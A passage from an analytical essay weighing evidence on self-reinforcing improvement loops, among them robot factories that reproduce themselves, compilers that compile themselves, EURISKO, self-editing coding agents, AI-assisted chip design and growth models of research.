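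Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, interprets this as collective learning, in which competing toolmakers build up a shared pool of knowledge, and applies the idea to computing. On Rosenberg's evidence, a toolmaker solved one customer's problem and then sold the solution to another trade. Each round took years, and the process needed new industries with new problems. That supports Chollet's view that a whole civilization does the improving. It's weaker support for his claim that better minds would not speed up the process, because at each step somebody had to notice that a solution from one trade would work in another.

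### More machines

Rosenberg began from studies, including one by economist Robert Solow, which found that new technology had raised American incomes far more than adding capital of the same kind had. Solow's model of economic growth explains why simply adding machines eventually stops raising incomes.

Suppose a town has 100 operators and 10 lathes, each lathe needs one operator, and a working lathe produces half a new lathe a year. If a tenth of the lathes wear out each year, the stock grows by 40% a year and reaches 100 in about seven years. Any lathes beyond that have nobody to run them, so the number of working lathes can then grow only as fast as the number of operators, however quickly lathes can make new ones.

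Solow's version is less rigid, because workers can make some use of extra machines. A common assumption is that doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by about 26%. The example below measures output in machines and assumes that a town puts 30% of its output into new machines and that 10% of its machines wear out each year.

| Machines per worker | Output per worker | New machines | Worn-out machines | Growth of the stock |
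|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 20% a year |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 9% a year |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2% a year |
| 5.2 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 | none |

As the stock of machines grows, output rises more slowly than the stock, while wear rises in proportion to it. Eventually all the new machines go to replacing old ones. Saving more raises the level at which this happens but doesn't prevent it. If better methods also make each worker 2% more productive every year, machines and output per worker both settle into growth of 2% a year, and only the improvement in methods keeps them growing.

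### Taking away the operator

If the lathes in the first example ran themselves, the stock would keep growing past 100 by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. This growth would be exponential, so the doubling time would not shrink, but it could be much faster than any economy's growth today. Damon Binder (2026) of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a shortage of workers is the main thing holding back physical production, since there is little point in building more factories without people to staff them. He calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour, around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks.

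Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, set out the sequence in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI systems first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories reproduce themselves about once a year. This estimate assumes today's physical technology but AI that can do all cognitive work. Very small machines that assemble things at the scale of molecules might come later.

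*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tests that figure against official US statistics on what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. These statistics can be used to calculate how fast the industries together could reproduce themselves if they reinvested all their output, a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The growth rates in the article imply the doubling times below. The middle column allows for maintenance and other stoppages, and the last assumes every plant runs every hour of the week.

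| What the estimate includes, step by step | With stoppages | Without stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

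Binder's figure of roughly a year comes from the same kind of US data, so its agreement with the table adds little independent support. Both estimates also describe an economy in which machinery has already risen from about 1% of output to 17%. That shift would take time, and Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two years.

Robots build robots today only with a great deal of human help. The Japanese company Fanuc has long used its own robots to assemble new ones, and other makers also use robotic arms on their lines. Yet in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that production was doubling only every eight years. Production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, but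 from a base so small, about 16,000 a year, that they call the trend anomalous. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. The slow growth of robotic arms shows that using robots to make robots isn't enough for rapid growth. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because growth is also held back by limited demand for arms that can do only a few jobs.

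### Materials, energy and time

Metal ores look like a minor obstacle. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the extra capital for mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc at two to three times the present level over the first several doublings, but mining is such a small part of the economy that all the ores together slow growth only slightly. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust it. Running everything on solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5, and using nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4, not counting delays or consumption.

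Construction time has a similar effect. A factory that takes two years to build ties up its materials for about one year on average, since builders install some of them near the end. A delay of that length for all buildings raises the economy's doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.2. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but Denain and Rivière say comparable projects outside China take two years or more.

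These corrections slow the loop without stopping it. The calculation is less convincing about particular parts, because averages across about 400 industries can hide a shortage of a single component. Robots need precision gearboxes called reducers at their joints. Denain and Rivière find that the world's entire output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold if manufacturers rushed to expand it, so this shortage would probably delay robots by a few years rather than limit them permanently.

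More depends on how complete the automation is. Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers released from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. Machines would then sit idle for lack of operators, as in the town with 100 lathes, unless somebody had automated the last task by then. Binder thinks somebody probably would have, but his growth calculation assumes it.

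## Compilers that compile themselves

Factories of self-running lathes remain hypothetical, but some software tools already rebuild themselves without human operators. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text programmers write, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Since a compiler is also a program, it can translate its own source code, which takes minutes.

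Most modern compilers also optimise, rearranging the machine code so that a program runs faster but gives the same results. If a program multiplies the same two numbers a million times, for instance, an optimising compiler can produce code that multiplies them once and keeps the answer. It seems an optimising compiler could optimise itself, then use the faster version to optimise itself again.

### Building GCC three times

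A new compiler needs an existing compiler to turn its source code into a working program. Programmers call this process bootstrapping. GCC, a free set of compilers used on most Linux systems, does it in three stages by default, according to the *Makefile Targets* page of its manual.

1. The compiler already on the machine translates GCC's source code. The resulting program, stage 1, follows all of GCC's new rules, but it may run slowly because an older compiler produced its machine code.
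2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. The result, stage 2, follows the same rules and also has the benefit of GCC's own optimisations.
3. Stage 2 translates the source code once more to produce stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical. Stages 1 and 2 may run at different speeds, but they follow the same rules, so they should produce the same machine code from the same source. The build process compares stages 2 and 3, and according to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch normally means that stage 2 contains a potentially serious bug. GCC's developers therefore rely on the compiler to stop changing after stage 2, and treat any further change as a fault.

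Suppose stage 1 takes ten minutes to compile GCC, and GCC's optimisations make programs run 25% faster. Stage 2 then takes eight minutes. Stage 3 is the same program as stage 2, so it and every later stage also take eight minutes. The two minutes saved in the first round are the only gain.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) imagines a compiler that speeds itself up by perhaps 20%, then by 3%, and after a few more rounds reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. For GCC, the second figure would be exactly zero. To get something like 3%, the compiler's output has to depend on its speed, for example because it searches for optimisations until a time limit runs out.

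In 2008 Yudkowsky worked through the case of an optimising compiler that compiles itself. If the compiler becomes 20% faster, it can do 20% more searching for optimisations in the same time. If the speed-up grows in proportion to the searching, the next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%. The speed approaches 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original, so the speed-up never passes 25%. Yudkowsky called the proportional assumption unrealistic. It overstates the gains, since a sensible search finds the most valuable optimisations first.

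GCC can also speed itself up through a profiled build, in which it counts how often each part of its own code runs and uses the counts to arrange its machine code better. According to the installation guide, this made GCC 3.3 about 7% faster at compiling C programs. Repeating this should add very little, because the rearranged compiler still follows the same steps and so produces nearly the same counts.

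### Futamura's projections

The Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura described a theoretical version of this fixed point in 1971. It uses a specialiser, a program that takes another program and part of its input, and writes a faster version with that input built in. For example, a specialiser given a tax calculator and this year's tax rates would produce a faster calculator that works only for this year.

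Futamura applied this idea to interpreters, which run source code directly and usually slowly. If the specialiser builds one source program into an interpreter, the result is a compiled program, which does what the source program does without interpreting it line by line. If the specialiser builds an interpreter into a copy of itself, the result is a compiler, because it can turn any source program into a compiled one. If the specialiser builds a copy of itself into another copy, the result can turn any interpreter into a compiler.

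Researchers call these three steps the Futamura projections. A fourth step adds nothing, because running the compiler generator from the third step on the specialiser produces the same compiler generator again. The tools become more general at each step, but they all depend on the optimisations the programmer put into the original specialiser.

### A faster compiler is not a better one

A compiler can be judged by how fast it runs and by how fast the programs it produces run. Compiling itself improves only the first. A compiler that runs twice as fast finds the same optimisations in half the time, and it finds new ones only if somebody writes them into its source code. It can then apply the new optimisations to itself and speed up once, but it gets no faster after that until somebody adds more.

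New optimisations often make a compiler slower because they give it more work to do. A programmer's blog post, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared two versions of LLVM, the software behind the widely used C and C++ compiler Clang. Version 11, from 2020, took about 2.2 times as long as version 2.7, from 2010, to compile the same code at the usual optimisation settings, but the programs it produced ran 10 to 20% faster.

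### Proebsting's law

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. Computer hardware was then doubling in speed about every 18 months. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reproduces his note, which puts the contribution of hardware at roughly 60% a year and that of compilers at 4%. His method was to compare the speed of programs with the compiler's optimisations on and off. He assumed that optimisation made typical programs four times faster and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years, which gives two doublings of 18 years each.

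Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, points out that Proebsting picked the numbers 4 and 36 to get a figure that resembled hardware's 18 months. Scott then ran the experiment on a 600 MHz workstation with SPEC95, a standard set of test programs. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs, which do a lot of arithmetic with decimals, 8.1 times faster. The 8.1 is less reliable because the optimised results came from the manufacturer and the unoptimised ones from GNU's Fortran compiler, so it partly reflects differences between the two compilers.

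GCC was one of the ordinary programs in the test, and optimisation made it 2.8 times faster. Scott dates the start of compiler research to 1955, so 45 years of optimisation could make a compiler that compiled itself roughly 2.8 times faster, a gain of about 2.3% a year.

Later, *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a post on the LLVM developers' forum, compared Clang versions 8 to 20 on eight programs. A video encoder ran 47% faster when compiled with version 20 than with version 8, while a chess program's speed did not change. In May 2026, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* found that performance improved by 5% on average from LLVM 20 to an unfinished version of LLVM 22, mostly because of a few programs. A translation program more than doubled in speed on one Nvidia machine, and ServeTheHome suspects that the new compiler had removed a bottleneck specific to that chip.

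| Source | What changed | Speed-up | Doubling time it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, ordinary programs | 45 years of research | 3.3 times | 26 years |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 years of research | 8.1 times | 15 years |
| The 2022 blog post | LLVM 2.7 to 11, ten years | 10–20% | 40–76 years |
| *Performance Regression in LLVM* | Clang 8 to 20, about six years | 11% | about 39 years |
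| ServeTheHome | LLVM 20 to 22, about a year | 5% | about 14 years |

No single row deserves much weight. The blog post tested a graphics library that its programmer had already tuned by hand, which left the compiler little to improve, and it describes its method as unscientific. ServeTheHome measured one short interval on a new set of tests. Still, none of these estimates is close to a doubling every 18 months, and they show no sign of steady acceleration.

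Compilers have probably helped their own development more by helping programmers. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* also quotes an estimate from 2003 that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. The estimate rests on one small exercise, writing a program that builds an index of keywords, which took a week or two in 1972 and took a good programmer an hour or two in 2003. It includes gains from reusable code, better languages, better education and faster machines as well as better tools. One exercise can't establish a general rate, but compiler writers in 2003 could plausibly do much more in a day than their predecessors. Optimisation did not advance faster as a result, which suggests that new optimisations were becoming harder to find.

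### EURISKO

Unlike a compiler, EURISKO could change the rules it worked by. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote it in the early 1980s. It ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which proposed new heuristics. Heuristics could also modify each other and themselves. For example, EURISKO derived "investigate cases close to extremes" from "investigate extreme cases". Most of the conceptual effort went into designing a language in which heuristics could usually be changed without breaking.

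Lenat applied EURISKO to several fields, including computer chip design. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. In 1981 EURISKO's fleet won the game's US national tournament, although the program had never played against a person. Lenat had sorted through its ideas and thrown out bad ones, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for the win.

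EURISKO's heuristics got better, and the better ones produced a few more improvements, but then the process stalled. Its gain was below 1 even with Lenat's help. Lenat came to think that the program lacked common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a long project to enter such knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. No one has cleanly tested either explanation. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 post, complains that Lenat never released the source code and that his introductory paper leaves even the program's main loop unclear. Copies of the code turned up in a public archive in 2023, but most of what people say about EURISKO's rise and stall still comes from Lenat's account.

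### Were these loops too narrow?

Yudkowsky used both cases in 2008 to explain why a self-improving program might stop. Neither the compiler nor EURISKO was nearly as good as its builders at finding improvements, so each made the few it could and then stopped. He expected a different result from an AI that could understand and redesign its own methods of thinking at least as well as its programmers could, because it could look for improvements wherever they could.

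A compiler that stops improving after one round of compiling itself is doing what its designers intended, and nobody expected it to invent anything. That is a good reason not to treat compilers as a precedent. Yampolskiy makes the same distinction, reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one.

EURISKO is harder to dismiss than a self-compiling compiler because it could revise the rules by which it revised its rules. Yudkowsky himself described it as a more closed cycle than anything before it. If a closed loop were enough, EURISKO's self-improvement should have taken off. Its failure shows that a program also has to be good enough at finding improvements, which Yudkowsky accepts in his argument.

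The sceptic can reply that every known self-improving program has met such a limit, and that proponents can always say afterwards that the program was too narrow. Unless proponents say beforehand how capable a program must be, no failure will count against their view. I think it is fair to ask them for that, but the record of failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the older programs were far worse than people at improving such programs. If narrowness was the problem, programs with broader abilities should get further before they stop, and recent coding agents offer a way to check this.

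### Coding agents that edit themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that programming suits experiments in self-improvement because automatic tests quickly show whether a change worked, and because the agent is itself software that it can edit.

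*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent called SICA that rewrites its own scaffold. On a random selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, its success rate rose from 17% to 53%. That is a much larger gain than any compiler has made by compiling itself. But the language model stayed the same, so the agent was making better use of a fixed ability. The paper reports that it was difficult to get the agent to propose changes that were both new and feasible, which is close to Yudkowsky's diagnosis of EURISKO. Poor early ideas could also hold back a whole run.

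The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) answers for coding agents the question Yudkowsky wanted Intel to answer for chips. It keeps an archive of agents, lets them rewrite their own code, and tests the results on programming tasks. In one comparison, the researchers used the same agent to write every change, so that improved agents could not help to make the next ones. Progress then stalled, which is good evidence that the feedback contributed to the gains. In another, they removed the archive and always built on the newest agent, and the system made very little progress because it needed to go back to older agents and try other routes.

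*Socratic-SWE* (2026) trains an agent with the help of skills drawn from records of the agent's own work. After three rounds, the agent solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. The paper reports that the gain "grows steadily" and contrasts its acceleration with the performance of a rival method, SSR. But the total gains after each round were 3.6, 5.8 and 7.8 points, so improvement slowed from 3.6 points in the first round to 2.2 in the second and 2.0 in the third.

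Three rounds are too few to tell how quickly the gains will fade. The second gain was 0.61 times the size of the first, and the third was 0.91 times the size of the second. If later gains kept shrinking by the first ratio, they would add about 3 more points in total, while the second ratio would give 20. On a set of 500 tasks, the last two gains differ by a single task. In the paper's longer run, SSR levels off early and *Socratic-SWE* reaches "a higher ceiling".

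## Computers that design computer chips

Engineers design each new computer chip with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. The new chip then goes into faster computers, which can run more demanding software for designing the next one. Naam saw this loop at Intel. Each cycle takes years, whereas a coding agent can rewrite its own scaffold and test the result quickly.

### From knives to software

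A modern processor contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. Engineers first write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip should do at each tick of its clock. Logic synthesis software translates this code into a list of logic gates, which are small groups of transistors, and the connections between them. Other software places the gates and routes the wires. At every stage, engineers verify that the design still does what they intended. A factory then prints the layout onto silicon, one layer at a time, by shining light through patterned plates called masks. After testing, the chips go into computers, some of which run the software used to design later chips.

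In the 1960s people did nearly all chip design by hand. Technicians cut the patterns for masks out of red plastic film with knives. Software then took over one step after another.

| When | What software took over | What people did before |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Drawing the masks | Cut film by hand |
| From 1973 | Simulating circuits, with a program called SPICE from the University of California, Berkeley | Built trial circuits and measured them |
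| Late 1980s | Logic synthesis | Chose and connected the gates |
| 1993 | Placing and routing blocks within the design team | Left this step to the chip manufacturer |
| 2001–2003 | Passing a design from one step to the next, and much of the checking | Moved designs between separate programs |

The last two rows follow the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009), a joint forecast by the chip industry. People still decided what each chip was for and wrote the RTL code.

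### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If computing takes a share s of the time and computers become k times faster, the job takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time. Suppose designing a chip takes 36 months and people spend 20% of that time, 7.2 months, waiting for computers.

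| Speed of the design computers | Computing | Everything else | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 720 months | 28.8 months | 62 years |
| Unchanged | 7.2 months | 28.8 months | 36 months |
| 2 times faster | 3.6 months | 28.8 months | 32.4 months |
| 100 times faster | 0.07 months | 28.8 months | 28.9 months |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 28.8 months | 28.8 months |

Infinitely fast computers would shorten the cycle by a fifth, or 7.2 months. If each generation of chips doubles the speed of the design computers, and nothing else changes, the first doubling saves 3.6 months, the second 1.8 and the third 0.9. Each saving is half the previous one, so this part of the loop has a gain of 0.5 and its effect soon fades.

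The table also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question about how Intel's engineers would do with computers from ten years in the past or the future. If ten years makes computers a hundred times faster, the old machines would delay the chip by decades (in practice, Intel would have designed a simpler one), while the future machines would save about seven months. So although nobody could design a modern chip without computers, that doesn't show that better computers speed up chip design much.

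The 20% figure is only an illustration. Designers also used each faster generation of computers to do more work. A chip with twice as many transistors needs at least twice as much simulation, so even on a computer that is twice as fast, the simulation takes at least as long as before.

Verification grows faster than that. Each extra bit a circuit stores doubles the number of states it can be in, so a circuit that stores 10 bits has 1,024 possible states and one that stores 40 bits has about a trillion. Nobody checks every state of a large chip, but engineers have to test more as the chip grows. Foster (2013), a verification specialist, warned that verification effort was growing at a double exponential rate, meaning that even its growth rate was rising exponentially. According to the 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, microprocessor teams already had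 twice as many verification engineers as design engineers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler* (2020) reports a rise in projects that spent more than 60% of their time on verification.

Faster design computers can't remove the time it takes to manufacture a chip. The 2009 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors estimated that manufacturing took weeks, while design and verification took months or years. Manufacturing was therefore not the main delay, but it still set a minimum time for producing a new chip, and engineers who found a mistake in the finished chips had to order new masks and wait for the factory again. Advanced chips have since become harder to make and now typically spend about three months in the factory.

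New factory equipment takes much longer to develop. Researchers began work on printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light in the 1980s, and manufacturers first used it for mass production in about 2019. Chip companies run several projects at once, which makes some of these delays less visible. A company that launches a chip every year may still spend three years on each one, so a chip designed from start to finish with the help of this year's chip would arrive three years later.

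### The design productivity gap

The number of transistors that factories could put on a chip grew faster than designers' ability to use them. In *Engines of Progress*, Spencer and Seitz (1997) put the growth in chip complexity at about 60% a year and the growth in designers' productivity at about 20%. On those figures, a design team would have to grow by a third every year, or about 18-fold in ten years, to use all the available transistors. According to Foster, the industry consortium SEMATECH warned in 1997 of a smaller gap, with complexity growing 40% a year and productivity 20%. That would still require teams to grow nearly fivefold in a decade.

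Foster notes that the industry never felt the effects. The main reason is probably that designers stopped designing most of each chip from scratch. ITRS estimates that an average designer could complete 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2009. This 300-fold rise works out at about 35% a year, although the roadmap's text gives 39.6%. The roadmap divides the rise among nine changes in how people worked:

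- Designers reused blocks from earlier chips and filled chips with identical processor cores. Together, these changes multiplied productivity by about 37.
- Better software, more abstract descriptions of chips and broader jobs for engineers multiplied it by about 8.

These are a consultancy's estimates, and they count a copied gate as a new one, but they suggest that reusing old designs helped designers more than faster computers did. Reuse is also a feedback loop, since each generation of chips leaves more blocks for the next. But extra cores are useful only if programmers can write software that uses them all. ITRS estimated that productivity in writing software closely tied to the hardware doubled only every five years, and that designing the software for a typical portable device in 2009 cost $29.6 million, compared with $15.7 million for its chip.

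The cost of the chip had hardly changed. The 2001 ITRS put the cost of the chip in a handheld organiser at about $15 million, and estimated that it would have been $342 million without the advances in design methods since 1993. The corresponding estimate in the 2009 edition, for a larger chip, was $1.8 billion. Nobody would have paid those sums, so they are best read as a measure of how much more complex the chips became. Designers used nearly all their extra productivity to make more complicated chips rather than cheaper ones.

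More recent evidence is mixed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, on a 2020 industry survey, reports that designs had grown and design times had shortened while team sizes stayed roughly flat. It attributes this to reuse, better tools and feedback between stages. But design costs have risen steeply for the most advanced chips. A widely quoted estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies puts the cost of designing a complex chip at about $50 million for the 28-nanometre manufacturing process of the early 2010s and about $540 million for the 5-nanometre process of 2020, though many chips cost far less.

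### What paid for the exponential

The price of computing fell by a factor of 200,000 in 30 years, according to a figure Spencer and Seitz take from *Fortune* magazine. That means it halved about every 20 months. Neither machine tools nor compilers came close to this rate.

The chip industry also spent far more each decade to keep up this pace. Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million, and Spencer and Seitz expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000. Before adjusting for inflation, that is a 400-fold rise, or a doubling every three and a half years. The largest factories now cost $20 billion or more. The number of researchers working to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, rose about 18-fold.

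The chip industry needed ever more researchers and money to keep progress exponential. If better chips had made chip research enough easier, a constant number of researchers with constant budgets could have done it. This suggests that the loop was too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own, although nobody can observe what would have happened with constant inputs. Better chips probably helped the next generation more through sales than through their use in design computers, because sales paid for larger teams and new factories. Even this feedback had limits. Spencer and Seitz observed that factory costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue.

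### Google's chip placement

Throughout those years, faster computers ran methods that people had written. In 2021, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system had learned one step of chip design for itself. This step, macro placement, is deciding where a chip's largest blocks, mostly memory, should go. Their positions affect how long the wires are, how fast signals arrive and how much power the chip uses.

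Google's team used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a score. The system puts blocks on a grid one at a time. Another program then places the small cells around them and calculates the score from estimates of wire length and of how crowded the cells and wires are. The team wrote that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The human layouts in their earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), had taken a production team several weeks.

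Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* claims that the method, now called AlphaChip, contributed layouts to three generations of Google's AI chips. AI companies train models on such chips, so here an AI system helps design the hardware for later AI systems.

Other researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. In 2022 a group inside Google reported that well-tuned simulated annealing did better. This decades-old technique makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, but his paper adds little independent evidence because it combined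 the two earlier studies. He also worked for Synopsys, which Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* describes as a competitor.

*Nature* added an editor's note and investigated. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objected that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips. They also said it had used a twentieth as many processes to collect training data and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early and chosen unrepresentative chips. According to their paper, *Nature* found Markov's concerns "entirely without merit" and published an addendum that upheld the work.

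Kahng's group then repeated its tests with most of these objections in mind and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). The group used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, raised the number of data-collecting processes from 26 to 256, doubled the recommended training and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine tests and scored better on Google's own measure in six, but AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in most of the nine. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, show the difference in the computing the two methods used.

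| Method | Wire length | Power | Running time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 64 hours | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 11 hours | 896 |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 20 minutes | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | under 12 hours | not applicable |

AlphaChip's score was also an imperfect guide to the quality of the finished design. Cheng and colleagues found that, among fairly good layouts, a better score went with somewhat shorter wires in the finished design but was almost unrelated to its timing. A system that learns from an automatic score can improve only what the score measures.

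On public designs, the critics have the stronger case. They were defending their own earlier study, but they published their scripts so others can check the results. They can't test the claim about Google's AI chips because Google hasn't released those designs. A model pre-trained on blocks from Google's chips may also work better on similar blocks. Even if Google is right about everything, cutting layout time from six weeks to six hours shortens a 36-month cycle by about 4%.

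### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Design software companies now sell AI agents that plan steps and run existing tools to carry them out. The three dominant companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all announced such agents or major upgrades in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, 2026). Cadence claimed "Level 5" autonomy, the top of its own scale, but one of its managers said this applied to a single bounded domain. Conventional programs check what the agents propose. Synopsys announced a wider range of agents in September and told Tom's Hardware that people would still control the approval checkpoints (*Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

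The evidence that these agents save time is weak. The companies or their customers reported all the speed-ups that Tom's Hardware found, and they measured different things against different baselines. The Chinese company Empyrean says its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one. ETN's Finnish article *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi* says Fujitsu reports 10–30% higher productivity in writing RTL code with a Synopsys agent. If writing this code takes a tenth of the design cycle, a 30% gain shortens the whole cycle by about 2%.

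*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) makes the bolder prediction that AI could explore thousands of possible designs in weeks instead of months or years. Chip architects now have to guess which programs people will run several years later. A shorter cycle would let them design for programs already in use, so faster design could plausibly produce better chips as well as earlier ones. But the paper's case that AI can handle the complexity of modern processors relies heavily on AI's success in other fields, such as chemistry, and the prediction covers only the early stage of a design.

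Agents could still raise the limit set by Amdahl's law, because they take over work that faster computers left to people. Suppose fabrication and testing take 9 months of a 36-month cycle, and agents eventually do all the design and verification almost instantly. The cycle would then be four times as fast, compared with 1.25 times in the earlier example. Any further speedup would require a faster factory and faster development of its equipment, and agents that run on the chips they design would have to wait for both.

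## Science that makes better science

Chip-making equipment is developed from physics and chemistry, and physicists and chemists do much of their work on computers. X-ray crystallography, which studies how atoms are arranged in crystals, is one of the clearer examples of this loop.

In 1912 Max von Laue and his colleagues in Munich found that a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots. Within about a year William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence were using such patterns to work out how the atoms are arranged in table salt and diamond. Larger molecules needed far more arithmetic. To see details half as large, a crystallographer has to measure about eight times as many spots and add up their contributions at every point in the molecule. In the late 1950s John Kendrew's group in Cambridge used about 400 spots for its first, blurred picture of the protein myoglobin, and nearly 10,000 for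 a much sharper one. The group did the sums on EDSAC, an early electronic computer, and then on its successor.

X-ray crystallography helps produce the computers it relies on. Manufacturers cut chips from large single crystals of silicon, and use X-rays to check each crystal's alignment before slicing it. Better chips gave crystallographers faster computers, which let them tackle larger molecules. In 1971 they opened a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, with seven structures, and it now holds more than 200,000. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on that archive. Crystallographers now use AlphaFold's predictions as a first guess when they interpret new X-ray data.

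People still chose the problems, grew the crystals and built the instruments, and X-ray checks are a small part of what made chips better. A chain like this shows that science feeds back on itself, but not how strongly. Economists estimate the strength by treating all research as a single process.

### The idea production equation

Most of them use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

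A is again the level of technology, dA/dt is its speed of improvement, and L is the number of researchers. Ord explains the other terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

- δ is the productivity of each researcher. It sets the overall pace.
- λ is how well researchers add up when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
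- β is how fast new ideas get harder to find. Existing technology helps research, but earlier researchers have already taken the easiest ideas, and β gives the balance of the two. If β is 0, a researcher always adds the same percentage to technology. If β is 1, a researcher always adds the same amount, and above 1 even that amount shrinks.

With a fixed number of researchers, only A changes, so the growth exponent is 1 − β. Growth is therefore slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. When β is between 0 and 1, better technology still speeds up research, but not enough to sustain exponential growth by itself.

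In practice the number of researchers has grown. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the research staff grows at rate n and technology grows at rate g, then the top, L^λ, grows at λn and the bottom, A^β, grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives g = r × n, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

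| λ | β | r | Growth of staff | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4% a year | 6% a year |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 4% a year | 2.7% a year |
| either | either | either | none | falls towards zero |

Growth returns to these rates after a disturbance. If technology gets ahead of its usual path, A^β rises relative to L^λ and progress slows down, and if it falls behind, progress speeds up. So neither case explodes, although r is above 1 in the first and below 1 in the second. Once the staff stops growing, technology keeps improving, but by smaller and smaller percentages. In the long run, each doubling of the elapsed time then multiplies technology by about 5.7 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. An r above 1 could produce a runaway only if L rose along with A, as it would if AI systems took over the researchers' work.

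### Jones in 1995

Some earlier growth models, such as the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

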